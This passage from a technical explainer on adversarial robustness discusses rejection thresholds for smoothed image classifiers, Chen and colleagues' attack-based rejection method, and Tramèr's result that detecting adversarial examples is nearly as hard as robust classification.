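All of these methods make the classifier more cautious, and how much caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful a refusal is. The linear penalty that Chen and colleagues propose can be used to choose a vote threshold. Suppose an attacker can change an image by up to 1.0, and a refusal after a change of size r counts as 1 − r of an error. Without a threshold, a change of 0.64 could switch the image with a 90/10 vote at σ = 0.5 to B, a full error. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker can't force a switch to B, and the worst outcome is a refusal after a change of 0.22, or 0.78 of an error. A threshold of about 0.76 is slightly better. It is just high enough to prevent a switch to B, and a refusal now takes a change of at least 0.28, so the worst penalty falls to 0.72. Any stricter threshold only makes refusals easier to cause.

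Chen and colleagues also built a classifier that runs a short attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if its label changes within a small distance. Like a GloRo network, it finds images near a boundary, but it gives no proof. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel value, they measured the average worst penalty per image. It was 0.039 when only refusals of unaltered images counted as errors, and it stayed at 0.039 when refusals after changes of up to 0.02 counted too. Counting those extra refusals raised the penalty for CCAT, the confidence-based method, from 0.168 to 0.926. With a penalty that falls with the square of 1 − r/ε, where r is the size of the change and ε is the largest change permitted, their method did worse than adversarial training with a simpler rejection rule, scoring 0.133 against 0.097.

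### How far refusing can extend protection

Refusals also have limits as a defence against attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a detector that labels the original image correctly and, for any change of up to ε, either keeps that label or rejects the image. He proves that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is just as accurate under changes of up to ε/2.

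The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The image found is within ε/2 of the altered image and so within ε of the original, where the detector never returns a wrong label.

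This search would take far too long for a real network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, more than of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a detector with very high robustness would imply a surprising advance in classification. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 2.9 implies 75% without refusals at 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. He suggests that such claims arose mainly because most of the designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attacks aimed at the detector itself.

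The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, we can build a detector for ε by rejecting every image whose label might change within ε/2. GloRo networks and the vote threshold both do this. This lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector also rejects correct labels that are not stable enough. Published certificates for changes to individual pixel values are consistent with the reduction. On CIFAR-10, a classifier reached 39% certified accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less for certificates, since unlimited computation could plausibly improve them.

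With a refusal threshold of 0.78, denoised smoothing with the ImageNet transformer labels 53.3% of the images correctly, and no change smaller than 0.76 can make it mislabel any of them. Without refusals, the same system certifies 48.2% at a radius of 0.75. The threshold therefore protects about 5 percentage points more of the images against wrong labels, but the system declines to label more than a quarter of unaltered images.

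Tramèr's argument starts from an original image with a correct label, so it doesn't limit how well a detector can recognise the X-ray. Detectors could get much better at recognising foreign images without a matching advance in robust classification.
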